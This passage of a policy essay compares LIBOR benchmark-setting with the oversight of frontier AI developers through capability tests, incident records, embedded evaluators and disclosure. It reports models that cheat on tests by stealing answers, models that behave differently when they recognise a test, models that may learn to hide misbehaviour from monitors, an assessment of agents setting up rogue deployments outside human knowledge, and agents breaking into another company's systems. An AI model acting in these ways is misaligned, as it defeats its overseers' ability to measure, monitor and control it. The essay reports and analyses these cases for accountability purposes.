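| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Each rule has some merit. A model that steals an answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. But finding the flaw that made this possible takes skill, and an evaluator worried about dangerous abilities may not want to score that as a failure. Discarding the attempts avoids having to choose, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

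A LIBOR submitter who chose the most convenient figure in an honest range might have moved his submission by a few basis points. Here the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR did not consider any of the estimates robust, so it still had to use judgement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores provided by OpenAI, the company under evaluation.

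Members of a pool could at least agree on a scoring rule before anyone saw the results. That would stop a developer from choosing whichever figure suited it, although a new model might cheat in a way the rule didn't cover.

Even a perfect capability test would not measure the probability of a catastrophe, just as SOFR does not measure how likely banks are to fail. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR considered what agents could do (means), but also whether they might try (motive) and whether the company's safeguards would stop them (opportunity). It thought that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make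 one very hard to shut down.

A capability test measures only what a model is able to do. If two developers have equally capable models, but one monitors all of its agents and the other monitors half, their risks will differ even though their test scores are the same.

Tests can also come too late. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That problem arose much earlier in development. Some models may also recognize a test and behave differently.

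### Incident records and outside checks

Incident records are closer to trades because they describe events that happened. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in just one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Even if that count is right, it is hard to compare with another company's, because the number of recorded incidents depends on how hard a developer looks.

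Suppose two developers each have 100 serious incidents in a year, and the first detects 80 of them while the second detects 10. If a pool compared the raw counts, the first developer would appear eight times as dangerous, and the second would benefit from detecting fewer of its incidents.

One remedy is to test the monitoring. An outside team could stage 50 harmful actions inside a company without warning the people who watch for them. If those people caught 40, the detection rate would be about 80%, and 80 recorded incidents would suggest about 100 real ones. That estimate would be too low if real misbehaviour were better hidden than the staged actions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it recently worked with METR on a stress test of its monitors and plans another assessment.

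METR's June evaluation raises the same difficulty. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, which suggested the company would also catch something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in recorded incidents could therefore mean that a model is safer or that it is better at hiding its misbehaviour.

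Outside replication could help separate these cases. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR found that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's rating of "very low" risk based on the report alone. It accepted the rating because its own tests supported it, as did the absence of any public sign that the model was automating research. If METR had checked only whether the rating was right, it would have missed the weakness of the argument, which might matter more for the next model.

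This kind of checking takes a lot of work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one of them described as often wrong or overconfident.

The main objection to demanding evidence is that the worst dangers may have no good test. If the pool accepted only measured results, a developer with a serious but unmeasured worry could not report it. A pilot that based LIBOR only on trades had a similar problem, since weaker banks' borrowing costs could disappear from the data in a crisis.

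A pool could accept developers' judgements but label them as such. Developers would report first on tests that an outsider had repeated, then on their own tests and incident records, and finally on conclusions based mainly on opinion. They would settle the method for reaching those conclusions in advance, as LIBOR banks eventually had to, and the administrator would publish how much of the pool's information came from each source. Readers could then see when a risk estimate of, say, 2% was mostly a guess, even if they couldn't improve on it.

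### Who appoints and pays the assessors?

During the financial crisis, the banks' own trade association ran LIBOR and asked its members whether they had been honest. AI developers have begun to allow closer scrutiny. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, the White House accord encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", though the government cannot make them comply.

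Six METR employees have worked inside Anthropic since October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a system of three levels, with METR at the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at the lowest. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, all of which study AI models' behaviour, as its first assessors. The terms vary a good deal:

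| Assessor | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Only what Anthropic approves |
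| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and records for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests for six weeks from early December | Results for released models only, with redactions of confidential material |

Anthropic and OpenAI chose all of these assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and that OpenAI may screen them for security and conflicts of interest. Both are reasonable grounds for rejecting someone, but a company that can reject individual assessors has some influence over who examines it.

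Anthropic likens its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison works for access but not for appointment, because a bank doesn't choose its inspectors and can't remove them.

Evaluators' payment arrangements also vary. METR relies on donations and takes no fees, though Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it has received free access and computing credit from AI companies. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture directly for its evaluations.

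Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it examines or depend on it financially. Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic when it took on the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argued against significant business ties of this kind. A pool could avoid the problem by charging every member a fee and having the administrator hire the assessors, so that no developer pays for its own examination.

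### Who sees the raw records?

The best evidence against Barclays was in its emails and phone calls. A supervisor who could speak only to approved staff would have heard the compliance department's reassurances in December 2007 and missed the submitter's written complaint about false rates.

OpenAI's assessors face limits of this kind. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety group, saying that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

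Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Under a rule like this, Barclays could have kept the submitter's complaint out of a public report until somebody found the borrowing records to support it.

Employees also have to feel safe talking. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva reports that two of them thought the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

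### Does the overseer want good news?

An assessor that needs a company's cooperation has a reason to be gentle. METR was unusually frank about this in its pilot with the four developers. It let companies leave silently until they agreed to have their information disclosed. It pushed back only on fairly serious redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stood by its conclusions but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It gave a similar warning about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

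Governments can also want good news. In 2009, the head of the Financial Services Authority discouraged another agency from investigating LIBOR, partly to protect financial stability. The American government has praised AI companies for policing themselves and does not want to slow the industry's growth. A regulator under that government might accept a reassuring report more readily than an alarming one.

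One objection is that a tougher system would learn less. Barclays misled the Financial Services Authority even though the regulator had legal powers over it. Anthropic, by contrast, invited METR in and showed it scores for unreleased models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic allowed that conclusion to be published shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public.

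A company may be less willing to cooperate after a bad report, and it can end a voluntary arrangement when outsiders most need it. According to The Decoder, Amodei has called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that can block dangerous models. Technically skilled evaluators could still do the testing, and the law would guarantee their access.

State law may provide part of this. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028, and California has planned a registry of auditors. An audit that a company cannot cancel would be a clear improvement on the accord, though 2028 is several generations of models away. A registry could exclude auditors who are unqualified or have conflicts of interest. But if developers could still pick and pay anyone on the list, auditors would have a reason to build a reputation for being easy to work with.

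### What confidentiality would cost

A pool could delay publishing each developer's report, as LIBOR's administrator eventually did with banks' submissions. Developers would report confidentially to the pool's administrator, which would immediately publish the five figures without names and add the names later.

Anonymity would be weak in such a small group. Each developer would know its own figure and could see the other four. If one developer had just had a serious incident, outsiders might well guess who had reported 20%.

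LIBOR's three-month delay would also be long for AI development. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first warning that the model might be at the "Critical" level, so with such a delay the public would have learned of the warning roughly two months after the release. The pool could instead require a developer to publish its named report by the day it releases the model, although this would restore some of the pressure to look safe.

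Secrecy also weakens the people best placed to embarrass a supervisor. Journalists could question LIBOR because they could see what each bank had submitted. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered, but readers could not judge the evidence themselves.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his defence that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Some secrecy of this kind is justified, since a full account of how to build a dangerous capability could itself be dangerous. But a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same explanation, so someone outside the company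 has to see the unredacted version.

Anthropic's August report shows what a careful outsider can add. The public version described AI as speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the figure was well below two.

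The pool's administrator could reduce this problem by publishing ranges instead of saying whether a figure is above or below a threshold. Assessors could also list any requests that were refused, as Transluce has promised to do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to Apollo's work with OpenAI.

Confidentiality would probably encourage honesty less among AI developers than it could have among banks. A bank that submitted a falsely low rate mostly feared its lenders, who could not have reacted to a submission they never saw. A developer may also fear the administrator or regulator who reads its report. If that reader can delay a release because of a 20% risk estimate, the developer has a reason to report 3% even if nobody else sees the figure.
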